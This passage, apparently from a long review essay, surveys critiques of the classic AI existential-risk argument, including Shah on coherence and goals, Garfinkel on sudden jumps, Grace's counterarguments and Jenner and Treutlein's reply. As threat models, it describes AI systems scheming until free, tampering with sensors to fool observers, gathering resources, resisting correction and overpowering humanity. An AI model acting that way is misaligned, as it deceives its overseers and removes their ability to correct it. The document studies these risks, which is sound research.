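Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but not to new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might then go only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller experiments. He also guessed that processors 1,000 times faster would speed up today's research by at most a factor of five. In these guesses, Yudkowsky granted Chollet that bottlenecks would absorb most of the gain. But that might do little to help Chollet's argument, since a century of progress would take two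 years at 50 times the normal speed.

In discussing culture, Yudkowsky cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters. He took it as a sign that human brains combine badly, so an AI might outdo human civilization with far less total brainpower. A chess game is a poor test of this because it leaves little room for the division of labour that makes science work.

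He also asked why an AI couldn't simply "eat the Internet". Language models have since done roughly that, and their success partly supports both sides. One training run can take in more writing than a person could read in many lifetimes, so an AI doesn't need a human upbringing to benefit from human culture. But the models got much of their ability from that culture, as Chollet's picture would suggest, and not from redesigning themselves in isolation.

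Yudkowsky and Barak responded differently to Chollet's claim that science progresses at a steady rate. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent decades, but blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single AI to have the same trouble. Barak thought progress had been accelerating because physics and computers improve each other, though he agreed with Chollet that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. He also disagreed with advocates of the risk argument. He thought there was a real chance of people creating a technology that destroys them, but saw no benefit in treating it as a new species. He preferred research on checking that software stays within set limits, whether it is Windows 10 or an AI.

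Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility. He objected to its certainty as much as to the near-certainty of enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil. Kelly was more cautious than Chollet. He called superhuman AI a remote possibility worth considering, like an asteroid strike, and supported work on giving AI values that match ours. Chollet expected civilization to eventually produce AIs more intelligent than a single person. Neither Kelly nor Chollet based his case on what goals an AI would have, so they did not dispute the premises about goals and power.

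### What benchmark scores have added

In 2017 each leading AI system did one thing well, which made it hard to test whether machine abilities rise together. Developers now run the same model on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results into its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

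expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When *α* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and a model whose capability is two units higher scores 88 percent.

A single number summarises models' benchmark results fairly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the best single weighted sum of scores accounts for about half of the differences between models. A second, much weaker factor separates out models that are good at carrying out long tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. The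 models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

This is evidence against Kelly's suggestion that machine minds can't be ranked, but it can be explained in two ways. Models may improve at everything together because one underlying ability drives all the scores, or because developers are working on many unrelated abilities at once to meet customer demand. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations. It took Claude's results as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's focus on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

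Newer models also beat older ones at almost everything, which pushes the correlations up. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60 percent typical of human intelligence tests. After he removed the trend over time, it explained 77 percent. On a smaller set of benchmarks, he reported that the share fell from 92 to 64 percent as models that reason at length appeared, but the 64 percent figure comes from only four models. Other researchers disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one analysis that found three with another that found one.

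A single scale works much less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking fits both. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore estimated four skills separately. By late August 2026, the best models outperformed every group of humans on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They matched skilled non-specialists on long practical tasks, and on abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. The data are thin, with scores for only 6 percent of possible test-taker and benchmark pairs, and four of the ten runs of the analysis put the best models below the average person on puzzles.

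Kelly was right that machine ability would be uneven. He also predicted that no AI would be general-purpose, which looks much less accurate now that one model can write software and answer chemistry questions. The results better fit the CITP post, which predicted that machines would surpass people gradually, in one dimension after another.

Kelly denied that ability was growing exponentially, but the answer still depends partly on the chosen scale. The Capabilities Index rises in a roughly straight line, while the length of task that AI systems can complete curves steeply upward. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* treats the two graphs as showing essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, and finds no good reason to think that equal distances on either axis represent equal gains in ability.

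Chollet now concentrates on how efficiently a system learns something new. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining, in which models learn from huge collections of text, had "plateaued on true generalization". That remark was about pretraining, so gains from other kinds of training would not refute it. His ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. When the third version, ARC-AGI-3, launched, Fast Company Middle East described it in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* as a test that humans could master and most AI systems could not.

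Chollet has also moved closer to the idea of AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder, his research lab, Ndea, wants to build systems that get better through experience and speed up scientific progress. He already expected AI to contribute to science in 2017, and he still rejects the idea that intelligence is a number that can rise forever, so this is not a retraction. He describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into general knowledge, and thinks this efficiency has an upper limit, just as a ball can only become so round. But he counts speed and memory separately, so a machine at that limit could still work far faster than people and remember far more.

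## Shah and Garfinkel, 2018 to 2020: sudden jumps and goal-seeking are assumed, not shown

Naam, Hanson, Kelly and Chollet made their careers mainly outside AI safety research, but the next two critics worked in the field. Rohin Shah, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published the post "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" in 2018. Ben Garfinkel, who studied AI governance and worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a sceptical talk the same year.

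Shah and Garfinkel objected that the published arguments relied on steps nobody had established. Shah disputed the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must pursue goals. Garfinkel disputed several ideas, including that one machine will suddenly become far more capable than all the others. Neither dismissed the danger. Shah wrote that he worried about AI systems with goals and thought people were likely to build them, and Garfinkel supported more work on AI safety.

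### The argument from coherence

The fourth and fifth premises of the 2014 argument concern what an advanced AI's goals would be and what those goals would lead it to do, but neither explains why it would have goals at all. The argument needs the AI to be goal-directed, meaning that it tends to choose actions because they bring about some outcome. Advocates had several reasons to expect this, including one from mathematics.

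*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay Shah later cited as an example of the reasoning he opposed, repeats a story from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. If they start in San Francisco and pay $20 for each taxi ride to a city they prefer, they will be back in San Francisco after three rides, having spent $60. That is a "dominated" strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Here, staying put does better. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would avoid the loss.

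For choices that involve chance, the standard result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a way to give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

expected utility = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

Each *p* is the probability of an outcome, and each *u* is its utility. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 10, 4 and 0. A gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers that gamble to getting the middle outcome for certain.

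Shah attacked an argument, based on this theorem, that intelligence alone seems to be enough to make an AI dangerous. A superintelligent AI would notice any wasteful pattern in its own choices that people could notice, and would fix it if that was worth the trouble. To us, it would therefore look like an expected utility maximiser. Many people agree that such maximisers are dangerous, because one with slightly wrong utilities would gather resources and resist correction.

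### The twitching robot

Shah accepted the theorem but denied that anyone could use it to predict dangerous behaviour. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the robot's next action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets the maximum score of 1 at every step, so it maximises expected utility, although it doesn't want anything in the ordinary sense. A program that always picks the option labelled "A" also maximises a utility function. Since every possible behaviour does, knowing that an AI maximises one doesn't help us predict what it will do.

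A researcher who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out under the post that the formula needs a correction. Suppose the twitching robot will break down after ten steps, for a total score of 10. If it instead spent one step plugging itself in and then twitched for another 99, it would score 99, so twitching until it breaks would not be the best strategy. The solution is to give the robot zero at every step after it first departs from its actual behaviour. Shah agreed and said he had been assuming a robot that runs forever.

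The construction works because it assigns utility to whole histories rather than to the state of the world at one moment. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays again to come home. The traveller ends up where she started with less money, but she wasn't exploited, because she wanted the trip. In principle, the person riding taxis around the Bay Area might also have wanted the ride.

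One reader suggested allowing only utilities that depend on the state of the world, which would rule out the twitching robot. Shah replied that he would then want to know why an AI would care about states of the world. He thought there were good reasons to expect something like this, such as people wanting machines that achieve things. But once someone gives such a reason, the theorem adds little to the case for expecting goals.

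Shah also suggested checking the intuition by imagining a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything perfectly. If AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But in that world the theorem requires hardly more than transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Shah thought it would be very strange if human extinction followed from that.

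His point affects two other parts of the 2014 argument, instrumental convergence and value fragility. In his paper on the drives of AI systems, an early source for instrumental convergence, Omohundro defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish. He shows what such a system would do but gives no reason to expect AI systems to be like that. Value fragility also needs an extra assumption. If a utility function gives each possible history of the world a 1 or a 0, then wrongly giving a 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe is a small error, not a catastrophic one. Small errors are dangerous when they concern something broad, such as whether people's experiences need to be real, and when the system pursues the flawed function as a goal.

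Shah agreed that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligent twitching robot, but this is a fact about people, and he wanted advocates to be open about relying on such facts. He later became more inclined to expect goal-directed AI. When he wrote the post, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, would be enough to produce general intelligence. He came to think this was more likely, and that deep reinforcement learning would probably lead to systems with goals.

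### Whether coherence still pulls towards goals

Few of the replies disputed Shah's logic. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agreed with him but treated the issue as more complex than he had. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* called his argument technically sound but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. A reviewer of Shah's post thought he had misread Yudkowsky, whose point was that *if* an agent has goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah answered that many readers had drawn the stronger conclusion, whatever Yudkowsky had meant.

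Grace gave the most developed reply. She objected that Shah had shown only that coherence rules out no behaviour, and that it could still make some behaviour much more likely. She also argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on what it actually prefers, not on whether an outsider can find some utility function that fits its behaviour.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go in the mornings. An outsider could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really prefers that its owner have money and a good membership, and has weighed these preferences inconsistently, then both the program and its makers have a reason to change it.

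Grace expected such changes to make systems more goal-directed. A creature that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a preference for one intricate sequence of trades. Once it settles on a rate, it wastes less and affects the world more consistently. But nobody knows how strong the pressure toward consistency is, so she did not conclude that advanced AI will have goals. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and are still inconsistent, and the pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

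In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah said that she had mistaken his target. She was explaining how a system that cares about things a little might come to pursue them consistently, while he had been attacking the inference that a system must care about things because it is intelligent. At the time, he thought it was questionable at best whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. They largely agreed once they had separated having goals weakly from having them strongly. Part of the dispute came from the original title of Shah's post, which used "imply" instead of "entail". In everyday speech, "imply" can mean "make more likely", and another commenter suggested the change.

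Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had a deeper objection to Grace's reply. He thought nobody yet knew what it would mean for a real machine to maximise expected utility internally. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the points run out. People could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die from too much damage, but a surgeon could not design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a good theory of health points would still be very useful to a doctor deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo accepted that, but thought the people using utility theory to reason about AI designs were more like the surgeon.

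AI Impacts' summary of the debate, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, kept Shah's logical point and treated the pressure Grace described as a separate question. Advocates had cited theorems to show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. *There are no coherence theorems* later went further than Shah by denying that any such theorems exist.

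A much later exchange under Shah's post clarified what advocates have to add. One commenter argued that training discourages aimless behaviour. If developers reward an AI for results, strategies that go round in circles lose out, and so would any preference for circular histories. Another replied that this is a perfectly good argument, but one based on how people train AI. To make the case for danger, advocates need a reason to think the system cares about outcomes, and then an account of what such a system would do if it were highly capable. The theorem helps only with the account. So Shah was right that the mathematics doesn't provide the reason, but advocates can find it in engineering, and this is easier when developers reward results.

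### Garfinkel's doubts about the standard story

Garfinkel gave the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* in London in 2018, at a conference of effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them were moving into careers in AI safety, and he wanted to know how good the reasons for doing so were. He discussed three possible reasons: AI might destabilise relations between countries, it might lock in bad decisions for a very long time, or, as Bostrom argued, it might cause a catastrophic accident.

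Garfinkel thought most writing about such accidents told roughly the same story. One AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system or person. Its developers then give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal single-handedly in a way they never intended. In the best-known version, the owner of a paperclip factory asks a superintelligent machine for as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all the world's resources into paperclips.

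Garfinkel found it hard to match this story to anything realistic. He offered no new argument against the sudden jump and told his audience to read Grace and Christiano. He developed the alternative in an interview published in July 2020 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He described AI systems taking over more tasks each year while individual systems gradually become more general. The first system that can do everything a person can might then already be better than people at most of it. It would arrive alongside many other extremely capable systems, some of them superintelligent in their own areas.

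This matters for safety because people would have more warning. Lempel and colleagues quote his comparison with climate change, which people have handled badly, but would have handled worse if it had happened overnight. He also thought small failures, including early and clumsy forms of deception, would probably appear before any catastrophic one.

Garfinkel also objected to the order of events in the paperclip story, where the machine is brilliant before anyone gives it a goal. In machine learning, developers usually choose the feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as that feedback shapes its behaviour. If ability and goals develop together, developers can notice bad behaviour while the system is still weak. He added that training already produces behaviour too subtle to specify exactly, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, so it wasn't clear why human preferences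 should be uniquely hard.

A commenter on Garfinkel's talk thought this misread the older texts. In those texts the jump comes from an AI improving itself, so the AI already has goals before it becomes superintelligent. Stories about typing a goal into an AI were meant to illustrate orthogonality, not to predict how AI would work. That reading seems fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection because, as the commenter acknowledged, developers have a chance to test an AI that has goals while it is still weak.

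The order of events in the story looks less odd now than it did in 2018. Developers first train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives them broad ability, and only then train them to behave as an assistant should. But this later training consists of feedback on many examples, which is very different from typing in a one-sentence goal. A model that already understands ordinary language is also less likely to misread a request for paperclips. An advocate can reply that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. The face example doesn't settle this, because nothing would lead a face-recognition network to behave differently when nobody is checking.

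### Predicting from most possible designs

In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel questioned a common argument for instrumental convergence, which infers that the systems people build will probably seek power because most possible goals would lead a very capable system to do so. He compared this to the mistake of predicting that planes will fly with open windows because most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of open and closed, and only one has them all closed.

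He made the same point about people. Someone could want the matter in a room arranged in countless ways, and nearly all of them involve tearing the furniture apart, but evolution did not give people wishes like that. He concluded that a forecast has to consider whether the process that produces a technology favours harmless designs strongly enough to outweigh their rarity.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proved theorems about the kind of inference Garfinkel criticised in conversation with Lempel and colleagues. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a single ending and the other to a choice of three. If the four endings have random rewards, the best ending is behind the second door three times out of four. So most reward functions favour keeping options open, which Turner treats as a form of power. He agreed that some reward functions make twitching the best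 strategy, but they are atypical.

Turner's results answer Shah's robot example better than Garfinkel's aeroplane example. Turner can reply that Shah's robot is possible but rare. Aeroplanes with closed windows are also rare among possible aeroplanes, yet engineers build them. Turner acknowledged that critics could say developers do not choose rewards at random, though he thought his results still revealed a real pressure towards seeking power.

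The window analogy also has a weakness. Anyone can see an open window before take-off, and builders would learn quickly from a plane that flew with one. An AI's goals are much harder to inspect, and training rewards behaviour that looks good, which may not come from good goals. The room example is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people don't want to scatter atoms, but they have cleared forests and driven other species extinct while pursuing fairly ordinary wishes. Garfinkel's objection therefore shows that counting designs is not enough, but it leaves open whether training favours harmless ones.

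### A second weak point

After Shah and Garfinkel, advocates of the argument had two objections to answer instead of one. Garfinkel's doubt about a sudden jump continues the objection from 2014, and he relied on some of the same people. Shah's post raises a separate objection, about goals rather than speed. If AI had no goals, the 2014 argument would fail at the step Shah identified, even if AI improved overnight. Shah's objection would no longer apply if AI had dangerous goals but improved gradually, but Garfinkel could still say that people would have time to notice and respond.

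Shah and Garfinkel also claimed less than Naam, who had argued that self-improvement would not run away. They said only that advocates had not shown what their argument required. Garfinkel told his audience that none of his concerns were decisive. He had found the classic arguments convincing at first, but in 2020 he told Lempel and colleagues that the newer ones often came down to a couple of recent blog posts. He was uncomfortable urging people to change careers on that basis, though he knew of no other cause with a watertight case. In 2018 he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI with its very long-term effects in mind. He stayed in the field, and by 2023 he was acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023).

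Shah chose his target less because of new evidence than because he was answering Yudkowsky's argument from decision theory, which is not one of the five premises taken from Bostrom's book. His construction needs no experiment and was already in print, so somebody could have made the same objection to the coherence argument in 2014. Garfinkel did appeal to machine learning, complaining that most of the classic writing came before the rise of deep learning. But he had also met researchers who once worried about an intelligence explosion and now argued for the danger without any sudden jump, so some advocates were already changing the argument while he was criticising the published version.

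Garfinkel called one possible cause of such changes "justification drift", in which people stay committed to a conclusion while their reasons for it change. He saw it in himself, because he had first worried about accidents but now gave more weight to conflict between countries. He thought the change might be sensible but was also a warning sign of motivated reasoning.

The critics' position in the field probably mattered as well. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* complained that "We have no good critics", because sceptical machine-learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth answering in detail. That left the detailed criticism to people who already took the risk seriously. They were more likely to look for a missing step in the argument, as Shah and Garfinkel both did, than to declare the whole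 idea impossible.

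## Grace, 2022: doubts about goals and about the fragility of values

Katja Grace already doubted the case for a fast transition in 2014, when she led the reading group on Bostrom's book. In 2022 she wrote a much longer list of doubts, "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" ("x-risk" means existential risk), for AI Impacts, the research project she runs. The post is dated 31 August but came out in October. Most of it is about what advanced AI systems would want and whether they could get it. Only one short entry near the end is about the speed of AI progress.

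Grace had not changed her mind about speed. She had once collected the arguments for expecting very fast growth around the human level, and she wrote that none of them seemed very compelling. But the argument she now criticised did not require fast growth.

### Three steps

Grace reconstructed the argument like this:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
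2. If those systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

By "superhuman" she meant somewhat more capable than the most capable human. According to a note, she based the outline on countless conversations with people in the AI risk community and on various reading. She names no single book or paper as her target, so nobody can check her outline against a text. But it is better evidence of what advocates were telling each other in 2022 than a critique of a 2014 book would be.

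Grace discusses an intelligence explosion as support for the third step, not as a step of its own. She lists two ways AI systems could take control and says that at least one has to work. They might destroy humanity quickly, using great skill at technology and strategy, and an explosion is one way they could get that skill. Or they might gain power and resources gradually, because they are more intelligent than the people they compete with. An advocate who gave up on the explosion could still argue that AI systems might get the skill in another way, or that they might take control gradually.

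Grace also answered two common arguments for very fast growth. The first is recursive self-improvement, and she replied that a feedback loop is alarming only if there is evidence that it runs fast. The second is that small differences between human and ape brains led to enormous differences in ability. She thought, as Hanson had, that the brain differences might have mattered mainly because they helped people communicate. She added that even if one powerful change in thinking did separate us from chimpanzees, AI researchers might not find the same change at the same point.

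### Several meanings of "goal-directed"

Grace's first objection is that "goal-directed" may mean different things in the first and second steps. The second step requires something close to a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever best serves its goal. Suppose one such system has the goal of making everything red and another has the goal of making everything a cube. A universe of red cubes would meet both goals, but if energy is scarce, each system has a reason to take it from the other. This reasoning implies that a great many goals are dangerous, provided the system takes every worthwhile opportunity to advance its goal.

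No physical system can maximise a goal perfectly, because the calculations would be too long. Grace used the word "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards a goal without fully maximising anything. She described a range of them, starting with an ordinary thermostat. A cleverer thermostat also controls the windows. Much further along is a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. She thought humans might not be very far along this range, though far enough to be alarming.

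Near the thermostat end, she imagined a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move north". With enough of these rules it might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to make the house tidier. Nothing in its rules would lead it to make itself more consistent either.

Companies have reasons to build robots like that and reasons to build something closer to the maximiser. Customers want to state an objective and leave the strategy to the system, which favours systems with goals of some kind. But if maximisers cause great harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, weaker versions should cause smaller harms, and customers would avoid those too. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*,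 Grace responded to the suggestion that systems with long-term goals will eventually win out because they are better at lasting. She said the same reasoning would predict a world full of far-sighted animals, but people breed cows because they are delicious, even though cows don't plan far ahead.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers directly from "customers want AI that gets things done" that "AI will try to control everything". It is weaker if the harm falls on people other than the customer or appears late. Grace partly acknowledged this weakness, since she expected the market to produce more goal-directed systems than would be best for society.

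### Pressures of unknown strength

Even if some pressures do make AI systems more goal-directed, the systems may not become goal-directed enough to be dangerous. Grace pointed out that the argument is missing two quantities, the strength of these pressures and how goal-directed a system has to be before it can cause a disaster. Nobody has found the threshold between a rock, which is harmless, and a perfect maximiser, which might be deadly.

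Her example concerns coherence. In 2021 she had argued against Shah that coherence does push systems towards goals. In the example, a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace guessed that repairs like this are rarer than repairs that help, but she did not know.

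Grace ended nearly every objection with a sketch of how the world might look if the objection were right. In the sketch for this one, demand is mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. Companies can easily build such tools, and training never produces an agent unexpectedly. The part about demand looks less likely now that AI systems can carry out much longer tasks by themselves. But a system can finish a long task without being anything like a maximiser, so her question about the threshold remains open.

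### Where value fragility came from

The second step relies on value fragility, the idea that an AI with nearly human values could still produce a worthless future. The usual source is *Value is Fragile*, a blog essay in which Yudkowsky (2009) asked readers to imagine a mind with almost all human values but without boredom, the wish not to keep doing the same thing. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might care about the feeling of discovery or love without caring whether it had really discovered anything or met anyone. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky was not sure that was possible.

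He concluded that human value has more than one component whose loss alone would leave the future worthless, though he did not claim this of every component. He said he was only stating the conclusion, and that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog.

Grace objected that Yudkowsky's examples all set a component of value to zero, so they are little evidence about an AI that cares slightly less about boredom than people do. She argued that people already differ from each other in what they value, so "human values" is a region rather than a point. If an AI's values fall inside that region, the future it brings about should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person's values. She also described a larger region around this one, made up of values that incentives can keep in line. Most of the time, even particularly evil people do nothing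 too terrible, because it isn't in their interest.

Grace used *d* for the distance between human values and the values an AI learns in training. Perfect alignment would mean that *d* is zero, but safety may only require a small *d*, and nobody knows how small. More training data should reduce *d*. If people also learn their values from examples, a similar process produces the differences between their values, so *d* might be about as large as those differences.

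Grace allowed for one large exception, called scheming, in which training produces a system that fakes good goals until it is free to pursue its own, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. In that case *d* could be almost anything. She gave no argument that scheming won't happen, so her optimism about small errors depends on developers avoiding it.

She also noted that even bad goals might be short-term. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to save up for better chess training. In an interview with Hear This Idea, she said she felt most hopeful about the step from having goals to having bad ones. This is the closest she came to naming a single weak point in her case.

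### Generated faces

Grace's best-known example concerns human faces. She wrote that faces are also fragile by Yudkowsky's standard, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. But neural networks trained on many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She showed eight computer-generated faces, which she said she had not picked for quality, and they all looked normal. She admitted that she had once seen a generated face made of neon green goo.

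A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Grace guessed that in 2009 writing values down had seemed closer to how people would give AI its values, and that people kept believing values were fragile after machine learning had changed the method.

Critics of the comparison asked what happens if a computer looks for the *most* facelike image possible. This could mean the most typical output of a program that generates faces, which is an ordinary face because the program is built to produce images like the photographs it learned from. It could also mean the image that gets the highest score from a program that rates how much any image resembles a face. A search for that image often finds a strange pattern that nobody would call a face. The scoring program has learned from a tiny fraction of all possible images,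 so it scores some of the others far too high, and a search for the highest score tends to find them.

The same thing can happen with plans. Suppose an AI can choose among a million plans, each with a true value between 0 and 100. It scores every plan correctly except for ten worthless ones, which it scores at 200. If it picked a plan at random, it would choose one of those ten only about once in 100,000 tries, but if it picked the plan with the highest score, it would choose one of them every time.

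When Hear This Idea put the objection to her, Grace answered that if the maximised image looks wrong and another looks right, people will presumably use the one that looks right. She added that she was somewhat confused about the point and hadn't thought it through. Her answer works for pictures, because anyone can see that a face looks wrong before using it, but it works less well for a complicated plan whose effects people can't judge in advance. People are also much better at recognising a face than at recognising a good future, so some training examples might look good without being good.

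The faces are therefore fair evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept from examples, including details nobody could have written down, but poor evidence about a system that searches hard for whatever scores highest on that concept. An AI could have goals without searching like that, just as someone who wants friends doesn't normally look for the person who would set off their sense of friendship most strongly. When discussing the first step, Grace had questioned whether advanced AI would search that hard, so her optimism about learned values depends partly on her doubts about goal-directedness. The gap between learning what people value and acting on it became a bigger issue once language models could discuss human values fluently.

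### Whether AI could overpower people

The longest part of Grace's list concerns the third step. Like Hanson and Chollet, she thought people owe their power mostly to shared discoveries and only a little to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Similarly, she argued, we should not expect a single AI somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society. But Grace conceded that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so this objection may make little difference.

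Grace raised other objections too. People will have AI tools of their own, and may refuse to trust AI agents with important work. The more intelligent side does not always win. Elephants, for example, don't rule gnats. Taking over the universe is also usually a terrible way to get what you want. Grace gave the example of wanting some good romance, where world domination would take far more effort than the improvement in her chances would justify. An AI might find domination easier, but the argument for existential risk works only if it is so much easier that it becomes the AI's best plan.

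Her last objection is that the argument proves too much. Most of its three steps still make sense with "corporation" in place of "AI system", because corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and have goals that don't exactly match people's. Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. If they are less dangerous because they consist of people, that reason should be part of the argument.

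Grace still considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, because enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly. But she did not see how anyone could think an existential catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Jenner and Treutlein's reply

On 19 October 2022, AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein published a point-by-point reply, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They said that Grace's outline of the argument was roughly the case they would make themselves, but they thought that existing work already answered most of her objections or that slightly changing the argument avoided them. They defended the claim that catastrophe will probably come eventually unless alignment research makes big advances, without addressing its timing or exact probability.

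Jenner and Treutlein made two changes to the argument. First, they called a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, whatever goes on inside it. The danger then depends on how difficult the objective is. A system that only drives a car from one place to another can be safe. But if the objective is something all of humanity can't currently do, such as preventing every disease, a system that reliably achieves it must find new methods, almost by definition. They expected most of those methods to include steps like gaining resources or manipulating people. Grace's robot made of reflexes might tidy a house, but it could not achieve an objective this difficult.

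Second, they stopped comparing humanity with an AI that is only somewhat smarter than one person. They argued that people will keep building more capable systems to do harder things, until some of those systems can disempower humanity. Competition makes this more likely. If one political party uses AI to place its advertisements, the other needs a system that can beat that AI, which is harder than winning an ordinary election.

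On value fragility, Jenner and Treutlein agreed with Grace about one kind of small error. Let *U*(*s*) be the true value of an outcome *s*, let *U*′(*s*) be the value the AI gives it, and suppose the two never differ by more than *ε*. If the AI chooses outcome *a*, while *b* is really the best one available, then

*U*(*a*) ≥ *U*′(*a*) − *ε* ≥ *U*′(*b*) − *ε* ≥ *U*(*b*) − 2*ε*

The middle step holds because the AI prefers *a* by its own scoring. So if no score is wrong by more than one point out of a hundred, the AI's choice is at most two points worse than the best option.

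The errors that worried them are tiny in most cases and huge in a few. In the example with a million plans, the average error is only 0.002 points, but the AI still chooses a worthless plan. Their own example is an AI that tampers with its sensors so that everything looks fine to people watching. An AI that learned its values from what people approve of might score normal situations correctly but also give this one a high score. Everyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it, so Grace's point that people's values differ from each other doesn't cover this kind of error. More data might not help either, because the training signal is the same for a good outcome and one that only looks good.

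### One version among several

The reply's discussion of overpowering humanity is its best evidence that Grace had attacked only one of several versions of the argument. Much of what she wrote on that subject concerns AI slightly above the human level, and Jenner and Treutlein never claimed that such a system could take over. Grace also wrote that AI systems might take power in the long run as they became more capable. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much time people would have and whether they would use it well.

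The new definition of goal-directedness achieves less, because it removes the ambiguity Grace complained about but adds a claim that very difficult objectives lead to dangerous methods. Jenner and Treutlein thought this was true of any objective they knew of that would make the world permanently safe from AI, but they admitted they were relying on fuzzy intuitions rather than precise quantitative arguments. Grace had asked how goal-directed a system must be before it is dangerous. The new definition raises a similar question about how difficult an objective must be, and nobody has measured that either.

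Their answer on value fragility applies directly to the argument as Grace wrote it. It is the most damaging part of the reply because it explains how an AI could learn human values very accurately on average and still do something terrible.

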